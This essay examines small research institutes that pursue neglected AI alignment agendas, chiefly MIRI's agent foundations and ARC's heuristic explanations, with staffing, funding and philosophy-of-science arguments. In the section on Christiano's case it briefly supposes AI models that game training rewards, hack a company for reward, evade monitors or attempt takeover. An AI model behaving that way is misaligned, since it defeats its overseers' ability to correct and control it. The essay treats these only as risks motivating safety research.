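# Dedicated research institutes as homes for neglected alignment agendas

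## What a dedicated institute is, and what MIRI and ARC set out to study

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of this work is done at the companies that build the systems, on existing models. A much smaller group studies mathematical and conceptual questions about systems more capable than today's, and some of them have done so for years at small nonprofits. The two main examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which until 2024 had a team studying the theory of rational agents, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theory team looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

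A research agenda is a stated problem, a proposed way to solve it, and the assumptions that make that approach seem workable. An agenda is neglected when few researchers work on it and few employers or funders support it, whatever its merit. A dedicated institute is a small organization, usually a nonprofit, that exists mainly to pursue one agenda or hired most of its staff to do so.

### How an institute differs from other employers

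In a university group, a professor usually picks the problems but is constrained by what the discipline's editors and hiring committees consider a good problem. Agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, fits that setting awkwardly. In a dialogue about the field, mattmacdermott, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel discussed whether it should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic field. Gietelink Oldenziel thought academics would join only if they believed the problem was tractable, interesting and open to their existing methods, and that money would not bring them over.

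A company safety team has more money than a dedicated institute and direct access to the models, but its members answer to an employer with products to ship. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, and Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety every year, found no named successor in 2025. OpenAI's managers do not simply assign topics, though. Arb also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything.

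An individual grant comes closest to offering the freedom of an institute, because the researcher does the work they proposed. But it normally lasts for a fixed term and doesn't come with colleagues.

An institute can offer protection, meaning the pay, time, colleagues and control over research questions that let someone continue unpopular work. It can supply all of these together for as long as its leaders and donors agree. But a team that talks mostly to itself can develop insularity, where outsiders cannot readily understand, check or correct its work. An institute can also fall into agenda lock-in, which means continuing an agenda because of commitments to staff, donors or a public position after the evidence no longer supports it. One way to guard against lock-in is to set a milestone, a result that the institute names in advance and whose absence by a stated date would count against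 the agenda. Leaders can also withdraw the protection at any time through a change of direction, a decision to stop or demote the agenda for which they hired their researchers.

Two funding terms matter for groups this small. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives money for a group and legally houses it, while the group runs its own work, so a team of four can take donations without first founding a charity. Restricted funding is money that the recipient may spend only on a purpose or team the donor has named, so a director cannot move it elsewhere when priorities shift. Grant lists in the field often show both practices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has separate columns for the organization, the charity that receives the money and the purpose of the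 grant. Its entries include an Agent Foundations Field Network.

### How few people is "few"

Arb's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates staffing for most of the agendas it covers. The estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The table compares a few of the large agendas with the small theoretical ones.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
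|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model by optimizing its outputs, mostly in company post-training teams | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Take a network apart into components and work out what each computes | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's internal activity into readable features | 50–100 |
| Developmental interpretability | Track how structure forms in a network during training | 10–50 |
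| Heuristic explanations | Formalize explanations of network behavior (ARC's agenda) | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study when a system that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Seek a theory of how minds form concepts, and when two minds share them | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Formalize agency, optimization, decision-making and related ideas | no estimate |

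At least fifty people work on iterative alignment for each one who works on heuristic explanations, even using the highest figure in ARC's range. Arb lists only eight names and ten pieces of recent work for agent foundations. Developmental interpretability is an intermediate case. It had its own institute, Timaeus, which has since joined Resolution, a much larger organization.

These numbers are rough. Arb's staff describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field and spent about two hours on each entry. They also say they mostly catch work that could already be written up as a paper, so they probably undercount obscure agendas more than popular ones. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 620 FTEs for all technical AI safety work in 2025, while Arb's three largest rows alone add up to at least 650. Unless many people appear in more than one row,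 the two counts must define the field differently, most likely in how they treat company post-training teams. Correcting for these problems would not close the gap between agendas with hundreds of FTEs and those with fewer than ten.

An agenda can have few staff without being neglected. "Scientist AI", the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's plan to build capable systems that have no goals of their own, also has an estimated 1–10 FTEs, but Arb lists six funders for it, including the Gates Foundation. The learning-theoretic agenda has three FTEs and four funders. Arb lists no funders for heuristic explanations or tiling agents, but this is surely a gap in the survey, since ARC must have money to pay its staff. The number of employers is a better sign of neglect. The five people Arb names under heuristic explanations have all worked at ARC or with it. If ARC closed today, it is hard to see who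 else would hire them to do the same work.

By the same reasoning, AE Studio, a company with about 15 FTEs on alignment, is not a dedicated institute. Its staff look for overlooked alignment ideas of any kind and are not committed to a particular one.

### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists it under agent foundations, with about ten FTEs, and as closed in 2024. That date applies only to the research program. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 but continues to work on public communication and policy.

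Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents are, how they reason about themselves, and when one can trust another. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the theory is meant to hold whether the agent is made of neural networks, other software, or neurons. MIRI's version drew mainly on logic and decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Others now use the name more broadly.

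To make the case for such work, mattmacdermott observes that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals we don't want them to pursue. He argues that existing mathematical accounts of agency do little to help anyone understand or avoid that, and that better ones seem within reach because so few person-hours have gone into the attempt. He regards the last claim as the controversial one, and the value of the agenda depends on it. A shortage of past effort is some reason to think that progress is still possible, but a weak one, since people also avoid problems that look hopeless.

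The tiling problem is an example of this work. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code or build its replacement, and the current version has a property its designers care about, such as taking no action without first establishing that the action is safe. The problem is whether each successive version will also have that property. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor, though only the property has to repeat and the rest of the design may change.

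An exact copy would raise little concern, but the reason to build a successor is that it will be more capable. The present version therefore cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could list and check each of the successor's future actions, it would have little need of the successor. Instead, it has to base its trust on general facts about the successor's goals and how the successor reasons.

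Mathematical logic makes the difficulty precise. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, S, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor would act only after finding a proof in S that the action is safe. The agent would like to conclude that any action the successor takes is therefore safe. To do so, it would have to prove from S itself that whatever S proves about safety is true.

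Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, rules this out. A system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent can therefore vouch for its successor's conclusions only where it could have reached them itself, in which case it did not need a successor. It could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, since S can often prove that a weaker system is sound. But then each generation can prove less than its parent, and after enough generations the agents can prove very little.

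No AI system in use decides what to do by searching for proofs, so the result doesn't describe a fault in an existing product. It matters as a test of concepts because it shows that, even in an idealized setting, a system can't justify trusting another just because they reason the same way, though this seems like the safest basis for trust. A theory of safe self-modification needs some other basis, perhaps one that uses probabilities instead of proofs. An answer for idealized reasoners might not carry over to networks that learn from data, which is a fair reason to doubt the agenda.

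The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists tiling agents separately from agent foundations and names only Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's team, under it. The titles of his recent pieces, *Understanding Trust* and *Communication & Trust*, suggest the broader question of when one intelligence can rely on another that it cannot predict in detail. People who deploy an AI system more capable than themselves also face that question.

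### ARC and heuristic explanations

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, founded ARC in Berkeley in 2021. A visitor who described a two-week stay there in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had known ARC by reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC's team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities became a separate organization, METR, in 2023. The theory team remained, at about the size given in the table above. Christiano left, then returned in 2026 as executive director, with plans to hire quickly.

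Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) look for methods that would still work in the worst case. According to *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, they are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down. This lets them discard most ideas without building anything. They accept that it may also lead them to miss methods that work because real networks have some convenient structure.

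ARC is looking for a heuristic explanation, its term for a formal account, weaker than a proof, of why a neural network behaves as it does. A proof about a network with billions of parameters is probably infeasible. Testing the network on sample inputs is easy, but it gives no reason to expect the same behavior on the next input. ARC wants something in between, and number theory has a good example.

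Twin primes are prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13, or 41 and 43. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them, yet mathematicians generally believe it, and the main reason takes only a few lines:

- The prime number theorem gives the density of the primes. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million that is roughly one in 14.
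- Presume that whether n is prime has no bearing on whether n + 2 is. The chance that both are prime is then 1/(ln n)².
- Add up these chances for every n below a million, and the sum predicts about 6,250 twin pairs. Continue past a million and the sum grows without limit, because (ln n)² grows much more slowly than n. The argument therefore predicts infinitely many pairs.

The presumption of independence is not quite right. If n is odd, then n + 2 is always odd too, which doubles the estimate. Correcting for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by three quarters. The corrections for all the primes combine to a factor of about 1.32, which raises the prediction for pairs below a million to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169. For neighbors, n and n + 1, the same method correctly reduces the estimate to zero, since one of the two is always even and the only such pair is 2 and 3.

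This is a calculation from default assumptions, not a proof, and it improves whenever someone points out structure that the defaults left out. ARC made this general idea precise. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* defines a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments, and estimates the expression's value in light of those arguments. In the twin primes example, the expression is the number of pairs below a million, and the remark about odd numbers is one of the arguments.

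Such estimates can fail. ARC's main assumption is that when something happens that was wildly unlikely on a heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason for it. This is called the no-coincidence principle, a name that goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives three examples. If there were only finitely many twin primes, there would have to be a reason. If a randomly assembled reversible circuit returned every input unchanged, there would have to be a reason for that too, because the heuristic odds against it are astronomical. And if a trained neural network behaves quite unlike one with random parameters, training must have given it some structure that somebody could in principle find and write down. The principle is a conjecture. It is supported by the many surprising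 mathematical facts that were later explained, but those cases were small enough for people to handle.

ARC's plan applies the principle to AI systems in four steps.

1. While a network trains, a second algorithm watches the process and records structure as it forms. The record is the explanation.
2. An estimator takes the explanation, the network's parameters and a description of the inputs the network will meet, and calculates how often the network will do some particular thing.
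3. Developers point the estimator at something that matters, such as the probability of a catastrophic action, including actions too rare to turn up in any test.
4. They then train the network further until that estimate is acceptably low.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a toy example to show what the explanation adds. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. Catastrophes then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs, so measuring their rate by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the structure could measure the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. The example takes the structure and the independence as given, but establishing them is the hard part, and real networks will not divide so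 neatly into independent conditions.

The estimator must also not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC calls this being "mechanistic", though it has no settled definition of the word. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tested, while the only available argument suggests an average output of 0. An ordinary statistician would estimate an average near 1. ARC's estimator should estimate 100 divided by 2¹⁰⁰, practically zero, until it receives an argument that covers the other inputs. This would be a bad way to estimate for everyday purposes, but ARC is worried about a network that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere, and the statistician's method fails on such a network.

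In 2025 ARC summarized its hopes in a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every network there should be an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network's own description, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random testing in the same computing time. Testing on k random inputs gives an average squared error of V/k, where V is the variance of the network's output, so the estimator's error must be at most V/k. An early version had a loophole, since the explanation could consist of the right answer written down in advance. ARC closed it by requiring good estimates, on average, across a large family of questions drawn at random. ARC aims to match random testing for networks in general, but expects to beat it by a wide margin for trained networks, which are full of structure.

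The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because only the estimator needs to use it. ARC differs in this way from almost all other interpretability research, the study of networks' internal workings, which usually seeks an explanation that a human can follow, even if only a partial one.

The explanation has to come from watching the training because studying the finished network could be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the finished code beyond what it outputs for each input, and a network's parameters might hide its workings just as well. An algorithm that ran throughout training would have access to each piece of structure as it formed. ARC's working assumption is that finding the explanation takes about as much computation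 as training the network, which would double the total computation.

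## Why an unpopular agenda may need its own employer

Agent foundations and heuristic explanations are both long shots. Any researcher who wants to see alignment solved could sensibly work on something more likely to succeed. But if they all do, the field has nothing else to try when the favored approach fails. Philosophers of science call this the problem of dividing cognitive labor, and most of them start from the model in Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

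### Why a field should not put everyone on its best idea

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. Only the models would have worked, so the chemists still don't know the structure. Each of them chose reasonably, but a planner for the whole community would have put a few people on the models.

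Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents, and most geologists dropped the idea. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it and turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley also held out, working on the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up, but he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a stubborn minority, since nobody could be sure in advance whether the minority would turn out to be right.

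The right size for the minority depends on how much each extra person adds. Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that the method produces an answer when n people work on it. In his simplest version, the first few people add the most, and the function is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly extra people bring the chance close to p.

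In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers and two approaches to its main problem. Approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) if n people work on it, and approach B succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/5)) if n people work on it. The outcomes are independent. The upper limit on A's probability of success is three times B's.

| People on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
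|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 12.6% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 17.3% | 66.4% |
| 18 | 59.0% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Moving ten people from A to B raises the field's chance of success from about 59.6% to about 66.4%. A's chance falls by only 0.3 percentage points, because 90 people can do nearly everything that 100 can. The ten on B have a 17.3% chance of success, which adds about 7 points because A fails in 41% of cases. The best split puts 18 people on B, but the first five provide about two thirds of the gain. A neglected approach can therefore be worth a few people's work even when it doesn't justify a large team.

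The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the two could not both succeed. On that assumption, the same ten people would raise the field's chance to 76.6%. If B could instead work only where A works too, the ten would add nothing, and the total would fall slightly, to 59.3%. A neglected agenda helps a field by giving it a chance of success when the popular ones fail, so a weak idea that would fail for different reasons can be worth more than a better idea that would fail along with everything else.

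Whether to split a field also depends on its size. In Kitcher's version, if both methods respond to extra people as slowly as A does and one is three times as promising as the other, splitting the field is better than putting everyone on the more promising method only if the field has more than about 22 people. Technical AI safety now has several hundred researchers, so it can put some of them on less promising agendas that would have been a poor use of its first two dozen.

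### When ambition already spreads people out

Kitcher found that selfishness could do nearly as well as a planner at getting people to work on B. He imagined chemists who want to win a prize, where everyone who worked on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it.

Suppose the invented example has one prize, and a coin toss decides which approach gets it if both succeed. While all 100 people work on A, each has about a 0.6% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B alone has only a 3.6% chance of making it work, but would not have to share the prize, and so has about a 2.5% chance of winning it. Others follow until B has about 20 people. The field's chance of success is then 67.0%, which is practically the highest possible, though nobody was aiming for that.

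Science has a real prize of roughly this kind in the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the rule as a way to divide resources among research programs so that society benefits most. He shows that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Alignment roughly meets that condition, since a second dependable way to align AI systems would be worth much less than the first.

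If ambition works this well, a neglected agenda needs no special employer. Researchers who saw that an approach was understaffed would join it for their own advantage, and if they stayed away, that would be some evidence that the approach was poor.

But that result relies on one person being able to make a useful start. Kitcher's other return function is S-shaped, so a few people achieve almost nothing, a larger group makes fast progress, and beyond some point extra people add nothing. The formula is p(3n² − 2n³/M)/M² for up to M people, and p for any larger number. Suppose approach B follows this curve, with the same ceiling of 0.2 and M equal to 20. One person alone then has about a 0.15% chance of making B work, much less than the 0.6% chance of a prize from staying on A, so nobody moves first. Moving together would leave each person slightly worse off in a group of seven and slightly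 better off in a group of eight. Once B had 20 people, none of them would want to leave, and the field's chance of success would have risen from 59.6% to 67.1%.

Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move the whole staff at once. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible. Someone who founds an institute and hires eight people for one agenda also moves a group of researchers at once. This is a better argument for institutes than the complaint that researchers follow fashion, because it holds even if everyone judges the agenda correctly.

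Ambitious researchers also need to know where the gaps are. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists scattered over a surface on which distance represents difficulty of communication. Each scientist chose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach it. Scientists who could see everyone else, up to about 24 units away, divided between the projects much as Strevens's model predicts. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project. When they could see less than 7 units, all of them did, because a scientist who can see only a few colleagues concludes that the harder project will never get enough people.

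### Whether alignment research is different

An institute is therefore useful where nobody would benefit from starting alone, or where pay and jobs depend on visible short-term progress instead of eventual success. In alignment, the promise of an eventual prize is a weak incentive. Kitcher assumed that everyone would recognize a correct answer. The chemists could check a proposed structure, but nobody can yet check a theory of how to trust an AI system far more capable than any that exists. Even if developers someday build such a system and nothing goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the theory contributed. Employers who can't tell whether long-term work is succeeding have to judge it by something else, such as publications, improved products or successful experiments.

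Researchers also need an income while they work. The possibility of credit at the end does not financially support a mathematician who spends ten years on the tiling problem.

Somebody also has to create the agenda before others can join it. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) describes the usual view of the priority rule as one about "pre-existing research programs". Agent foundations was not a program until people at MIRI and a few others wrote down its problems, so at first no amount of credit could have drawn anyone into it. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that an invisible hand only partly determines who works on what in science. Institutions do some of this deliberately, for instance through the people they train and recruit.

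Not knowing what others are doing is a smaller problem in alignment than in the simulated community, because the field is small and anyone can look up Arb's headcounts. People do disagree about the ceiling, the chance that such an agenda would work even with enough people. Muldoon and Weisberg found that scientists also distribute themselves badly when they don't all know each project's chance of success, and alignment researchers agree much less than the scientists in any of these models.

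A good objection to all this is that an agenda with few researchers may be one that well-informed people looked at and rejected for good reasons. This is plausible because many people entered the field to prevent a catastrophe, and they often look for neglected work. They are close to Kitcher's altruistic scientists, who will take up an approach they think inferior if this helps the community. Some donors think the same way, and for years they gave MIRI millions of dollars for research that few academics would have funded.

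Few people would work on a promising agenda that offered no jobs, and few would work on one that nobody thought promising, so headcounts can't show which explanation is right. On balance, alignment seems to have the problem in part. It has no dependable reward for long-term success, and its theoretical agendas had to start from nothing, but it has had more money for unusual ideas than most sciences. Such agendas therefore probably need somebody to assemble and pay a group, though this is much weaker evidence that any particular agenda deserves one.

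### What an institute supplies, and who can withdraw it

An institute protects an unpopular agenda in several ways, which depend on different people and can end separately. The most obvious is salary, which can be ended by either the donors who fund it or the leaders who decide who gets it. ARC's 2025 job posting offered most researchers between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, depending on experience. Few theorists would have to take a pay cut to leave a university for ARC, though some could earn more at an AI company.

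Donations arrive irregularly, and an institute can even them out with savings. In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI reported that from 2019 to 2023 its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020). It projected $5.6 million for 2024. These figures cover the whole organization, not only its agent foundations team. MIRI had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had cut back its plans for alignment research. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for a little over two years at the $6.5–7 million it planned to spend in 2025.

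Savings of this size free researchers from frequent grant applications. A typical individual grantee has to persuade a funder again every year or so, which is easiest with results an outsider can appreciate. MIRI went five years without a public appeal. Its savings were never quite secure, since it kept most of them in stocks and bonds. It credited a strong market for part of its 2024 balance, and a bad year could have reduced that balance instead.

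The same savings made the leaders less dependent on the donors who had backed the research. MIRI began to scale back its alignment program in late 2020 and 2021, when donations were plentiful, and moved toward communications and governance in 2023. When it parted with the agent foundations team in 2024, it had money for more than two years, but its leaders had concluded that alignment research was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. Someone who made an unrestricted gift in 2020 to support the mathematics had no say in how MIRI spent it later. MIRI also did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for its new work. Reserves therefore protect an institute's staff from impatient donors, but not from leaders who lose confidence in the research.

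Control over research questions is harder to define. At the time of the 2025 posting, most people at ARC worked on research problems independently, and the whole team discussed priorities at a weekly meeting. The team was small enough that a newcomer could have real influence on what it did next. But this freedom was limited to work on ARC's agenda. ARC wanted to hire people who could contribute to that agenda, and a researcher who stopped believing in heuristic explanations would have had little reason to stay. The director can also change the agenda, and with it what everyone is free to work on. A tenured professor, by contrast, has strong rights to change topics but little access to colleagues who would follow.

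Of the things an institute provides, colleagues may be the hardest to get elsewhere. People who accept the same premises can work on a lemma together without first arguing about whether the problem is real. ARC estimated that a typical researcher spent about a quarter of their time collaborating. It had four permanent team members and between zero and three temporary ones, so one resignation would have removed a quarter of the permanent staff. ARC shared an office with several other safety groups, including METR and Redwood Research. This led to more conversation about AI, but those groups had their own agendas.

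It isn't clear how many such colleagues a theorist needs. The critical-mass argument is strong if eight people can achieve far more than eight times what one can. This is often true of an experimental laboratory, which needs expensive equipment and several kinds of skill, but it often isn't true of mathematics. The tiling and learning-theoretic agendas both continue with very few people, and ARC's staff worked alone three quarters of the time. AI may reduce the number needed further. Christiano says that AI models can increasingly do ARC's technical work, and in 2026 he was looking for someone to lead its automation.

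Newcomers, on the other hand, depend on the institute almost completely. No university offers a degree in heuristic explanations, so the people who know the subject have to teach it themselves. ARC teaches newcomers through visiting positions, which it offers all year and which typically last ten weeks. Most of its team started as visitors. It prefers a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, but its 2025 posting welcomed people with no alignment experience, and even people with no research record. Applicants for theoretical work took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a short call and then spent a day on site. ARC expected to invite between a third and a half of its visitors to stay full-time.

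A ten-week visit lets someone try an unfamiliar subject without giving up a career, and lets ARC judge people whose published work is in another field. Visitors take up a good deal of a small team's attention, and with three in the office, ARC would have had almost one for each permanent member. This route can also close without warning. ARC paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to resume around August, and during those months the main way to join work on its agenda was closed. A university department that skips a year of hiring barely affects its discipline, because other departments are still training people.

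Some of these services could come from elsewhere. For example, funders who are bad at judging unusual proposals could choose some of them at random. Shahar Avin, who has studied this idea, notes that random funding leads to more significant discoveries than peer review in some models of scientific communities, though he calls the models fairly abstract. A lottery might well help individuals whose ideas offend reviewers, but it would not bring eight people together to work on one problem, and a winner would have to win again when the money ran out.

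### Evidence from biomedical research

Some evidence from outside AI supports the claim that scientists do better work when nobody demands quick results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, employs biomedical scientists while they remain at their universities. It chooses people rather than projects, gives them great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Scientists with ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of biomedical research, face shorter review cycles, commit in advance to particular deliverables and can easily lose their funding after a failure.

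Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared Howard Hughes appointees with NIH-funded scientists. They could not assign scientists at random, and Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing well. So they built a control group of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the appointees'. Then they measured how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

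Appointment to Howard Hughes was associated with about 39% more publications and about 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The appointees also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their research also moved toward new topics. These changes are what one would expect if the appointees had started taking larger risks.

The study cannot rule out that Howard Hughes is good at spotting people who are about to do their best work anyway, since their past papers would not show this. Howard Hughes investigators also had more generous support, so the effect may not come from patience alone.

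Even if the effect is real, an alignment institute resembles the Howard Hughes Medical Institute only in part. Howard Hughes appoints scientists with outstanding records, while ARC takes people who may never have worked on its subject. Citations are a reasonable measure of success in biology, where thousands of other scientists decide what to cite, but not in a field of eight people. The Howard Hughes appointees also used their freedom to change direction, whereas an institute with one agenda gives its staff time but discourages them from leaving that agenda. Azoulay and colleagues therefore provide decent evidence for long contracts and tolerance of failure, but none for tying those benefits to a single idea.

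### Christiano's case for ARC

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he gave a detailed argument for its agenda and, unusually, included numerical estimates. The argument starts with his guess that existing methods of alignment and control, which are the popular approaches, have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

His reason is that those methods could fail together. Many researchers study how training shapes a model's behavior, to make good behavior more likely. But a capable enough model might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set it up. Others build monitoring systems, or change training so that it does not encourage a takeover. These approaches may stop working once humans can no longer recognize a malicious action even when someone points it out. Better detection of misalignment would reveal the problem but might not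 provide a way to fix it. In terms of the invented example, Christiano thinks most of the field is working on A, even though its projects have many different names.

Christiano also doubts that people could wait for the failure and then find an alternative. Delaying AI development might gain them months or years, but he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Researchers would spend much of that time on emergencies, and AI systems might still be unreliable at the conceptual work that mattered most. Preparing now would make sense if the systems that cause the trouble will be much like today's, and he thinks they will be. He points out that his 2016 description of transformative AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and he sees little conceptual difference between a model that hacks into a company to earn a reward and one that tries to take over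 a government.

ARC can succeed only if the no-coincidence principle holds for neural networks and finding the explanation of a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. Christiano considers the first condition very likely to hold but puts the second at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. He estimates that its work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

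That reduction of 0.4 percentage points is compatible with a 10% chance of success. If success would halve the risk of takeover, ARC's work in the next few years need only raise the chance of success by about 4 percentage points. This figure is below 10 because it excludes what ARC or others would have achieved anyway. Alternatively, if existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down and ARC independently has a 10% chance of success, both happen in 2.5% of cases. ARC would have to prevent a takeover in about a sixth of those cases to produce the 0.4-point reduction.

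However, the estimate implies that ARC is unusually effective. Suppose ARC had ten researchers and every group of ten in technical AI safety lowered the remaining risk by the same 2%. The field has about 620 full-time equivalents, or 62 such groups, which together would reduce a 20% risk to about 6%. Hardly anyone expects that from a few years of work. Christiano accepts the implication, since he describes ARC as an exceptional opportunity that few others can match. But a reader who thinks ARC is only as good as the average safety project should use a much lower figure.

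A backup's value depends most on its independence, and the case for independence here is reasonably good. Whether networks have explanations that an algorithm can find is a different question from whether training happens to produce obedient models. But both approaches could fail together if AI capabilities advance quickly, because existing methods may break down early and ARC will have had fewer years to finish. The 10% estimate may therefore be too high in the cases where people would need the backup.

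Christiano finds some support for his riskier premise in the history of mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain the patterns they noticed. For example, a short heuristic argument accounts for the number of twin primes, even without a proof. But patterns that people notice by hand are likely to be ones they can also understand. Training adjusts billions of parameters to improve a score, and nothing in that process favors behavior with a short explanation.

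Another candidate for a backup besides ARC is the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to understand networks well enough to train against what they find. Christiano says this is similar to ARC's approach, though he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed. Many more people already work on reverse engineering networks than on ARC's agenda. If some of them could do what ARC hopes to do, ARC contributes less than it would if nobody else were trying.

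All of these figures come from ARC's founder, who was recruiting for it when he published them. He has had unusual opportunities to work elsewhere, so his choice to lead ARC is good evidence that he believes his estimates, but weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who put ARC's chance of success at 2% and accepted his other estimates would expect ARC to lower the risk by 0.08 points instead of 0.4, and might still want a few people to try.

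Those people don't necessarily need their own employer. An AI company that accepted Christiano's 10% could hire the same team and give it more computing power. But Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work, and an employer who shares the community's view would have no reason to hire the team. A small institute needs to convince only a director and a few donors.

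## What the protected researchers produced and how outsiders judged it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its focus areas, organized reviews of some of MIRI's best recent work before deciding how much to donate.

### What the 2016 reviewers thought of MIRI

MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own, a question close to the tiling problem.

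Only four of the five existed in writing. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read each of those four, from a group made up of Paul Christiano (who later founded ARC), Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly how it would help anyone build safer AI.

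Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a theorem-proving program can reason about its own logic. Its one outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

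The comparison with a student applied only to a selection of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so a donor could still reasonably have hoped for more.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But then it is hard to see what evidence an outsider could have gathered in a reasonable time.

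The advisers also generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are deep neural networks, so this objection looks stronger.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. MIRI (2016) announced this as the largest grant it had received to date.

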